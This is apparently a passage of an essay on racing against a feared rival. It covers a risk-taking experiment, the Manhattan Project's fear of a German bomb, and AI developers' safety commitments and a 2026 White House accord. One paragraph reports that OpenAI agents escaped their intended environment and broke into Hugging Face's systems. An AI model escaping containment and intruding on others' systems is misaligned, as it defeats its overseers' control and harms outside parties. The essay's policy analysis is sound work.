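| You choose Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| You choose Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player with the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But the winner, or each player in a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

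These rules imply the following average earnings per player in a nine-round race. The last column gives the actual share of Unsafe choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival that is always Safe | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

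Unless the risk is low, two players do far better if both always choose Safe than if both always choose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice is enough to beat a rival who always chooses Safe, because a tiny advantage decides the race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general taste for risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum was 10%, but the researchers added that version later, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The effect of the maximum risk is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other differences between participants.

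#### The rival's last move and the gap between players

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

Part of this may reflect differences between pairs, since two players who both tend to take risks will seem to be copying each other. A second analysis allows some pairs to be riskier than others throughout. In that analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe by a factor of only about 1.3, and the effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

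The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. If both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. A player must choose Unsafe two more times than the rival to gain a full step, so this is a small effect for a large gap. The effect is barely significant when the analysis includes each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

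The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of causation. The experiment gives some evidence that unsafe behaviour spreads between competitors, but only weak evidence that laggards start it.

It also gives little evidence about fear of a particular rival. Each player had one anonymous opponent, assigned at random, and losing cost the same whoever the opponent was. The opponent could do nothing to the loser after winning, so was not hostile in the sense used in the AI race models. The opponent's recklessness did not matter to the other player either, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. The players' only reason to stop an opponent from winning was that they wanted the £2 prize themselves.

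### From students to companies and states

The harms in these experiments were small. In Amsterdam, a harm of 100 points was worth €1.25, and participants received enough starting money to cover their likely losses. Nobody in the race experiment could lose more than they had earned in the race.

Goeree and colleagues tested whether the stakes mattered by adding a final round in which everything was worth ten times as much. Behaviour was mostly the same, except in the sealed-bid auction with the largest harm, where revenue rose from 88% of the predicted amount to 117%. One such difference among six versions of the auction could be chance, but it appeared where bidders had the most to fear. Even at these higher stakes, the harm was only €12.50, so we can't infer from this test how a government would respond to a threat to its survival.

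Spite may be even harder to measure on this scale. A student can annoy a stranger for very little money, but a company might not act on the same feeling if doing so cost billions. On the other hand, the heads of rival companies may have disliked each other for years, whereas Bartling and Netzer's participants met a new anonymous opponent in every round.

The tendency to leave the blocking to someone else is more likely to carry over to companies, because it comes from the incentives, not inexperience. But companies can talk to each other, sign contracts and form joint ventures, which the students in Amsterdam could not do. The experiment therefore can't show how often a group of companies would fail to block a newcomer.

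There seems to be no experiment on the choice BSN made, which was to give up its own chance of winning so that a tolerable third party could beat the rival it feared. In Hu and colleagues' open auction, a regular bidder can leave early and hope that the other regular bidder wins, but it cannot commit before the bidding starts to staying out. Park and colleagues' participants could hold back for a third bidder, but they benefited from that bidder's victory and had no feared rival to stop.

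Such an experiment would be easy to run. Jehiel and Moldovanu's example, in which the winning bidder would have done better to stay out, needs only three bidders and an opening stage in which each decides whether to enter. That bidder would have to work out that the others will bid less if it stays out, and then trust them to reason the same way.

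## The race against a German atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Nazi Germany to build the first atomic bomb. Historians know more about it than about any other race to stop one feared rival from winning, and some supporters of a national AI programme take it as their model. It also provides a test of motive, because the Allies learned late in 1944 that Germany was far from building a bomb. Anyone who was working only to stop Hitler from getting one could have left the project then.

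### The letter to Roosevelt

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted to warn the American government that fission could lead to a bomb. He wrote a letter to President Roosevelt but was not famous enough to be sure of a hearing, so he persuaded his old friend Albert Einstein to sign it, as Houghton (2013) recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence.

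In a letter that the Carnegie Endowment (2005) reproduces, Einstein (1939) wrote that a bomb was conceivable but far from certain, and that a single one, carried by boat, might destroy a whole port. He gave two reasons to worry about Germany. It had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American research. These suggested German interest but did not prove that a bomb programme existed.

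The letter is dated 2 August 1939 but did not reach Roosevelt until October, according to the Library of Congress (2020). Alexander Sachs, who delivered it, recalled Roosevelt agreeing that the aim was to make sure the Nazis "don't blow us up".

For two years the American government spent little in response to this fear, and it began to spend heavily only once a bomb looked feasible. Houghton reports that its first grant for atomic research was $6,000, and that it had spent only about $300,000 by November 1941. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would function. American scientists accepted the idea in mid-1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942, eight months after the United States entered the war.

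### What the Allies believed

By the summer of 1942, American scientists agreed that Germany was ahead. According to Houghton, their estimates of its lead ranged from six months to three years. On 22 June 1942, Arthur Compton, who led the research in Chicago, wrote that he did not see how the Americans could catch up unless the Germans had missed something or military action delayed them.

Some of the evidence was hearsay. Szilard passed on a story that Germany had achieved a chain reaction, which he had heard from a friend, who had heard it from the son of a German physicist. The story was false, but it was alarming because the Americans did not achieve a self-sustaining chain reaction until December 1942. Peter Debye, who had run the leading physics institute in Berlin, had brought better information in 1940. He said he had been forced out and that practically everyone in Germany who knew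 about atomic physics was now going in and out of the building.

Most of the other evidence was about what Germany could do. It had uranium mines, strong industry and the only large plant in Europe making heavy water, which can help sustain a chain reaction. It had also captured laboratories in Paris and Copenhagen. Above all, it had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best theoretical physicists, who had toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down every offer to stay.

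Houghton considers the fear of a German bomb reasonable given what the scientists knew. The fear was specific to Germany. American intelligence made little effort to investigate atomic research in Japan, because it believed that Japan lacked the raw materials and industry and had too few physicists.

British scientists had more reassuring evidence. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) describes how Peierls followed German scientific journals in the first years of the war. He found that the leading physicists were still publishing on other subjects, and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. The Americans probably never studied the journals systematically.

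But even evidence that the Germans were behind could be a trick. In late 1941 Klaus Fuchs, who worked with Peierls, judged that a German paper on separating types of uranium had little practical value, but warned that it might be a "blind". In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of the Los Alamos laboratory, read a newly published German paper that suggested the Germans were far behind, but he too warned that they might be faking ignorance.

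The fear of a German bomb therefore lasted into 1943. In August of that year, the committee overseeing the project reported that if the war dragged on, Germany might have a usable bomb first, and the United States might have to "stand the first punishing blows". Makhijani (1995) quotes this report in *"Always" the target?* and says that the chemist Harold Urey wanted to warn the public about a possible atomic attack that summer.

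### What Germany had decided

By then Germany had long since decided not to try to build a bomb. In December 1941, with the war in Russia going badly, Germany ordered a stop to research that would not produce results in time for the war. The German army handed its uranium project back to a civilian research council. In a February 1942 report, the army's researchers planned to build a reactor first, perhaps to power ships, and said they could not yet judge the prospects for an explosive. In June 1942, the month of Compton's letter, the munitions minister Albert Speer became convinced that pursuing an atomic bomb was futile and put the money into the V-2 rocket instead.

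Popp and colleagues put Germany's wartime nuclear budget at about 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion.

They also consider whether Germany could have built a bomb if it had tried, and conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach. Germany might have had a few bombs made from plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, in 1944, but only if it had started a large, well-run project by about mid-1940. Even then the chance was small. If they are right, Germany's only chance had passed about two years before the Manhattan Project formally began.

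Historians disagree about how hard the German scientists worked. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, argues that they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that nobody in the project worked out the basic physics of a bomb. Both sides agree that the Nazi state never began the industrial effort that a bomb required.

After the war, some of the Germans suggested that they had deliberately avoided building a bomb. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, finds no proof of this. He lists, as one of the better explanations for why they didn't build one, that the Germans did not fear an Allied bomb the way the Allies feared a German one. He rejects the popular idea that there was a true race and that the Nazis nearly won it.

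The Allies feared a German bomb, and their secrecy probably helped keep Germany from fearing an Allied one. Much of that secrecy was meant to hide the project from Germany, as Wellerstein (2013) explains in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*. Walther Gerlach, who ran the German research at the end of the war, said in captivity that he and his colleagues had known nothing about the enemy's uranium work. In the contest models, two rivals who fear each other spend far more than two who don't, so Germany might have tried harder to build a bomb if it had known what the Allies were doing.

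### Fear and the risk of burning the sky

The Allies did not know which way of making bomb material would work, but fear of a German bomb made them willing to risk money on several kinds of plant at once. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, and the plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, about $390 million. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also worried that the Germans would use forced labour and ignore safety precautions to go faster. AI developers have the same worry about a reckless rival.

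Some of the scientists also considered a much worse danger. Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb could heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. Fusion releases energy, and if that energy made more nuclei fuse, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton told Oppenheimer that work on the bomb should stop if there was even the slightest chance of such a catastrophe. He said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. In terms of the AI race models, Compton's enmity was well below 1, however terrible he thought a Nazi victory would be.

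Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, dismissed the idea almost immediately. In a 1991 interview, which appears in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled that Teller had given the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski, whose calculations settled the question.

Fusion in the air would heat it, but hot air also radiates energy away. If the air would lose energy faster than it gained it at every temperature, the reaction would die out. Konopinski, Teller and a colleague set out this argument in detail in August 1946. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed the most dangerous plausible value and found that the losses were still larger. The safety margin became thin at extremely high temperatures, but heating enough air to that point would have taken a far bigger bomb than any they were planning.

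This version dates from a year after the first test, so it may not match the wartime calculation exactly. It also ends by calling for more research, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that the physicists considered the matter settled before the test on 16 July 1945. Enrico Fermi joked about it by taking bets on whether the bomb would destroy the world. James Conant, one of the project's senior scientific advisers, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

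It is hard to tell from this how much risk the scientists would have accepted to beat Germany. The check needed only a few theorists, and there is no sign that it slowed the project. Because the answer was reassuring, nobody had to choose between winning the race and protecting the world. Germany had also surrendered two months before the test, so preventing a German bomb was no longer a reason to take any remaining risk.

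Hitler heard about a similar danger. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that a chain reaction might turn the earth into a glowing star. But Inside Science attributes Germany's decision mostly to practical difficulties.

### The Alsos mission

Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far Germany had got. According to the Nuclear Museum, two physicists in Italy told the team that a German bomb would take at least ten years, but the physicists had not worked for the Germans and could not be sure.

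The mission reached Strasbourg in November 1944. The German physicists there refused to talk, but according to HistoryNet, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, found a large collection of their papers. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was not likely to have one soon. Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable* on a later book by Houghton points out that this search on the ground settled the question and that earlier intelligence mattered less. The Allies could disprove their fear only by invading German territory.

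In the race that Vickers studied, a defender who wants only to stop a challenger has no reason to continue once the challenger cannot win. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, acted this way. He had joined to give the Allies a deterrent in case Hitler got a bomb. He explains in *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical study, that the slow progress of the American work made him doubt Germany could be first, but he stayed in case Germany found a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

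Holdren's obituary *Retrospective* calls Joseph Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

### Why everyone else stayed

Without a German threat, the Allies' stake in the bomb shrank to its stand-alone value, but the cost of finishing it had also fallen. The project's workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, and many of those workers were building plants that were now largely complete. A bomb that would not have been worth $2 billion at the start could still be worth the much smaller sum needed to finish it. So the decision to carry on shows only that people had enough other reasons to continue by then, not that the original fear was false.

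#### Japan and the Soviet Union

The most obvious reason was that the United States was still at war with Japan. Some scientists told Rotblat that a bomb would save many American lives by ending the war quickly.

Officials had considered Japan as a target much earlier. Makhijani found that when the project's overseers first discussed a target, in May 1943, they favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. This was partly because they still feared Germany, and thought the Japanese would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that the bomb might be used against Japan, and in April 1945 Groves wrote that the target "was always expected to be Japan".

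Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, were surprised when Makhijani told them about the 1943 discussion, because during the war they had believed Germany would be the target. Groves later gave evidence that the target had not "always" been Japan. According to Time's *Historical Notes*, he said that on 30 December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, Roosevelt was prepared to use the bomb on Germany if necessary. That was weeks after Goudsmit's discovery in Strasbourg, which suggests that Roosevelt valued the bomb as a way to win the war as well as a defence against a German bomb.

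The Soviet Union may have been another reason. In *Rotblat Account*, published in 1985, Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though Rotblat did not claim to remember the exact words. There is firmer evidence that James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, opposed sharing atomic research with the Soviet Union. Some historians think intimidating the Soviets was the main purpose of bombing Japan, while others think it only strengthened the case for ending the war quickly. Either way, this motive explains the choices of a few officials better than those of thousands of scientists and engineers.

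#### Money, careers and curiosity

Officials also had to justify what they had spent. Congress was asking questions about the project in 1944, and Jack Madigan of the War Department joked that if it failed, Congress "won't investigate anything else". In March 1945 Byrnes warned Roosevelt in writing that failure would bring relentless investigation and criticism. These remarks are good evidence of political pressure, because Byrnes and Madigan made them at the time and had no reason to pretend to worry about their reputations.

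When Rotblat asked scientists why they had stayed, they most often cited curiosity. They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. A few agreed with him that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers. Most, he thought, were content to let others decide how to use their work. This is Rotblat's impression of colleagues he disagreed with, drawn partly from conversations long after the war, but they had little apparent reason to invent such unflattering motives.

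#### Secrecy

Some scientists may have stayed because they did not know that the danger was over. Groves kept them out of policy discussions and did not routinely tell them what Alsos was finding. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos made Rotblat promise not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

The work continued from Germany's surrender in May 1945 until the test more than two months later. Secrecy cannot explain this, because everyone knew after the surrender that there would be no German bomb.

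In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first made the detailed terms of surrender public and Japan had refused them. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defence might be to strike back in kind, but that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

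The petition supports the view that these scientists had been sincere about the German threat, since their demands changed when it ended. But they objected to using the bomb without warning and did not ask Truman to stop building it. In Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, Wellerstein argues that Szilard only seemed to change his mind, because the scientists had set out to build a deterrent and the government gradually turned it into a weapon for striking first.

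The war with Japan, curiosity and the money already spent were all reasons to continue the project, so we cannot tell from the records how much each mattered. Rotblat's choice does show that at least one person joined because of the German threat and left once it had gone.

### Would there have been a bomb without the fear?

We cannot observe how the United States would have pursued the bomb without a German threat. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief science adviser, gave the president two reasons for the project in a memo, saying that the bomb might decide the war and that it would be extremely serious if the enemy got it first. The first reason is the bomb's stand-alone value, and the second is the harm from a rival's victory. Bush did not say whether either would have been enough alone.

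The fear was sincere. Compton and Urey expressed it in private to people who already supported the work, and the government sent a mission into a war zone to check whether it was justified. The fear was also partly mistaken. The scientists had good reason to think that a bomb in Hitler's hands would do enormous harm, but they overestimated how likely he was to get one. The reports they relied on were mostly about Germany's abilities, which were real.

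In hindsight, the Allies could have gone more slowly without letting Germany win. They could not have known that in 1942, and if Germany had started a large project in 1940, going more slowly might have been a disaster. A single case cannot show how often such fears are right, or whether other races would also continue after the feared rival drops out. Einstein later called the letter he signed, which helped start this race, "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997).

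## What AI companies have said and promised about their rivals

OpenAI, like the Manhattan Project, began partly as an attempt to beat a feared rival. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. They and several others announced OpenAI that December.

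Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, in 2014. In a February 2016 email, Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be really bad news, because he thought its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". In terms of the AI race models, he feared a hostile rival more than a reckless one, because he worried about who would control an AI that worked. By September 2017, OpenAI's founders also feared each other. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote that they shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, but that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could make him a dictator too.

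Private emails are usually better evidence of motive than public statements, but these emails have weaknesses. Altman wanted Musk's support, and a warning about Google was a good way to get it. The emails became public because Musk later sued OpenAI, and each side in a lawsuit prefers to publish what helps its case. Altman may also have simply wanted to build AI himself, in which case ambition and fear of Google would both have led him to do so.

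Whatever the motive, this added a competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model each extra team makes the race more dangerous. Another joined in 2021, when Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it was worried the last stage of AGI development could become a race with too little time for safety. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would vary from case to case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

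This promise in OpenAI's charter depends on which rival is ahead. OpenAI would give up its own chance of winning for a rival it could tolerate, much as BSN did when it helped Nestlé win Perrier. If the rival is careful and shares OpenAI's aims, OpenAI has almost nothing to gain from beating it except profit and prestige. The charter makes no such promise about a reckless or hostile rival.

BSN made its withdrawal final by selling its shares. OpenAI has taken no comparable step, and it decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough to deserve help.

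By September 2026, the situation described in the charter no longer seemed far away. OpenAI's leaders were openly talking about the arrival of AGI, according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026). Anthropic, which presents itself as a safety-conscious developer, was winning by Karpf's account. But the two companies kept competing, and OpenAI's leaders called for restraint across the whole field. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep advancing responsibly at full speed for much longer. On that view, OpenAI could argue that no rival is safe enough to qualify, so the promise does little to constrain it in practice.

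### Lowering safeguards when a rival is careless

OpenAI said in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, that it could lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

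The clause applies to any rival, whatever its position in the race. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 60%. OpenAI could in principle weaken its safeguards until they stop only 61%. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't use OpenAI's change to justify going lower still, because OpenAI's safeguards would remain stronger. The clause limits how far the companies can lower each other's safeguards, but one company without such a rule can lower the standard for everyone.

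The argument for this clause is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help making a weapon will look for the least protected model, so extra safeguards on a second model may achieve little. But each unsafe system adds to the risk of losing control of an AI, and a rival's carelessness does not make OpenAI's own system safer. If two developers each run an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is 19%. OpenAI could still take this difference into account, since it has to judge the effect on overall risk before lowering any safeguards.

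### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, in which a clearly bad actor such as a rogue state was advancing so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. At first, an ordinary commercial competitor could not release Anthropic from the promise. In October 2024 Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

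Anthropic gave up this approach on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

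This argument concerns rivals' recklessness rather than enmity, because it doesn't depend on what a rival would do with an AI that worked. Under the easing-off rule, it succeeds only if Anthropic is much more careful than whoever would take its place and would lose much of its lead by slowing down. The policy contains no estimate of either.

#### The conditions in Appendix A

Anthropic replaced the old promise with three narrower ones, which appear in an appendix on competitors:

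| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it can contain catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
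| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises do not cover a close competitor that cannot show its AI is safe. A careful leader has the most reason to fear a reckless rival in this case, and Anthropic has left itself free to race then.

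A single careless competitor near the front cancels the second promise, even if several careful ones are more likely to take Anthropic's place. This gives the careless competitor too much weight. As an earlier example showed, easing off may still be the best choice for a leader with one careful rival and one reckless one.

The first promise is closer to the theory. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader is as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic would likewise use its lead to make its AI safer, and would stop doing so when the lead ran out. Roussel and colleagues' model gives some reason to pause for longer, because a strong leader can do better by pausing even if a laggard exploits the pause.

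Both promises to delay also apply only when there is clear or strong evidence about other companies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in, and it has not promised to delay in that case.

#### What has changed since February

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since then, most recently in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The three promises are the same, but Anthropic has changed the definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when the first two apply.

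In February, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under the July version, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research, with further acceleration likely to follow. If computing power and better methods together normally improved AI by a factor of 9 in a year, doubling the speed would improve it by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year.

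In July Anthropic also clarified that the second test does not count a speed-up that only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. If AI tools made progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace stayed constant because other sources of improvement were declining, that would not be enough to trigger the promises to delay.

Another change makes the policy sound more cautious. Since April, Anthropic has stated that the appendix does not prevent it from pausing in other situations, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic calls this mostly a clarification. The decision is still Anthropic's, so a competitor or regulator cannot rely on it to pause.

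#### The criticism and the company's answer

The obvious criticism is that Anthropic dropped a promise just as keeping it was about to require sacrifice. By its own account, the situation it feared had not arisen. Anthropic also wrote the new conditions and judges whether they apply.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over its race with OpenAI, wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who supported him, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Curi and colleagues quote Hubinger as believing that Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. If he is right, Anthropic's safety level may be too low for racing to protect anyone.

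Anthropic (2026) explains the February change with reasons that have little to do with any particular rival. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. It had also expected more government action than it got. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A RAND report on protecting AI models from theft found that stopping the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

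This last reason answers part of the criticism. If no company can meet a standard alone, a company that promises to pause until it meets that standard is promising to stop indefinitely. Anthropic writes that it could have defined the later standards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose. However, the difficulty of the strictest standard doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't promise a shorter pause when a careless competitor is close.

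The same post contains some evidence that restraint by one company can be useful. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its first one, and that governments in California, New York and the European Union later began to require such policies. Rivals therefore copied at least the written policies, but it is less clear whether they would also have copied a pause, which requires a much larger sacrifice.

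### Asking everyone to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon accelerate its own development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Sutskever (who now runs Safe Superintelligence) and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

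The statement refers to the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, and doesn't name a feared rival. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could agree that all four companies were moving too fast, but they were very unlikely to agree on which one would be the worst winner.

They wanted the option of a slowdown, but they did not ask for an immediate one or promise to slow down themselves. In a comment below the statement, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, writes that nobody is willing to stop alone and that survival depends on coordination. Sutskever warns that the plan works only internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

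These people gave up little by signing, but it may still have been useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the risk falls within a certain range, companies will either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects the others to do. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly to help everyone see that others also recognised that coordination might be needed. He also wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

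#### OpenAI's warning in September

OpenAI's leaders made their own appeal for restraint between two announcements of the company's progress. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a leap towards AGI. On 6 September Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously. On 8 September the company announced that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Curi and colleagues, AI executives and researchers want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose a restraint that they feel unable to exercise alone.

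OpenAI did exercise some restraint. In August its AI agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its development work in response. On 28 September it halted the release of another model over safety concerns. The next day Altman said on television that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

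These steps are better evidence than the essays, because OpenAI lost time by taking them while its competitors kept working. They also show that a company near the front can slow down a little without waiting for an agreement. But OpenAI was responding to failures in its own systems, so we can learn little from them about how much it feared a rival.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*; Rugaber and colleagues). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

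The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give the staff who do this work enough authority. They also promised to hire an independent auditor and set up a board committee to read the internal and external reports. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they would also try to keep their models from hacking into other systems.

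The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a first compliance review by the board committee |

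There is still no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

The accord is voluntary, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*), but the steps he announced give no company the right to inspect another. Each company hires its own auditor and reports to its own board. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

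For a leader that fears being overtaken, the accord's main gap is that it does not limit speed, the problem Gan's model highlights. A company could meet every deadline and still develop its next model as fast as before. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the danger.

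The audits could still help companies learn whether they are as careful as they believe. That would require the auditors to use comparable standards and share their findings with the other companies. The companies have not publicly agreed to either.

Anthropic's appendix treats a clear lead as a reason to slow down, because a company that is well ahead has room to do so. Trump drew the opposite lesson from being ahead. Asked about cooperating with China, he said, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?"

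### Which promises depend on rivals

Some of the promises hold whatever a company's rivals do, some depend on how rivals behave, and some depend on who is ahead:

| Promise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful project and help it (2018) | Which rival is ahead |
| Anthropic will pause if its safeguards fall behind (2023, now replaced) | Nothing, except in an extreme emergency |
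| OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer is careless (2025) | Any rival's behaviour |
| Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead (2026) | Who is ahead, in this case Anthropic itself |
| Anthropic will delay until it matches its close competitors' precautions (2026) | The behaviour of every close rival |
| Anthropic will make an effort to copy a better safeguard (2026) | Any rival's behaviour |
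| Six companies will set up controls, audits and board committees (2026) | Nothing |

The table omits *Pacing the Frontier* because its signatories made a request but no promises. Anthropic's current policy also includes plans that the company expects to carry out whatever others do, such as maintaining its existing protections against helping people make biological weapons.

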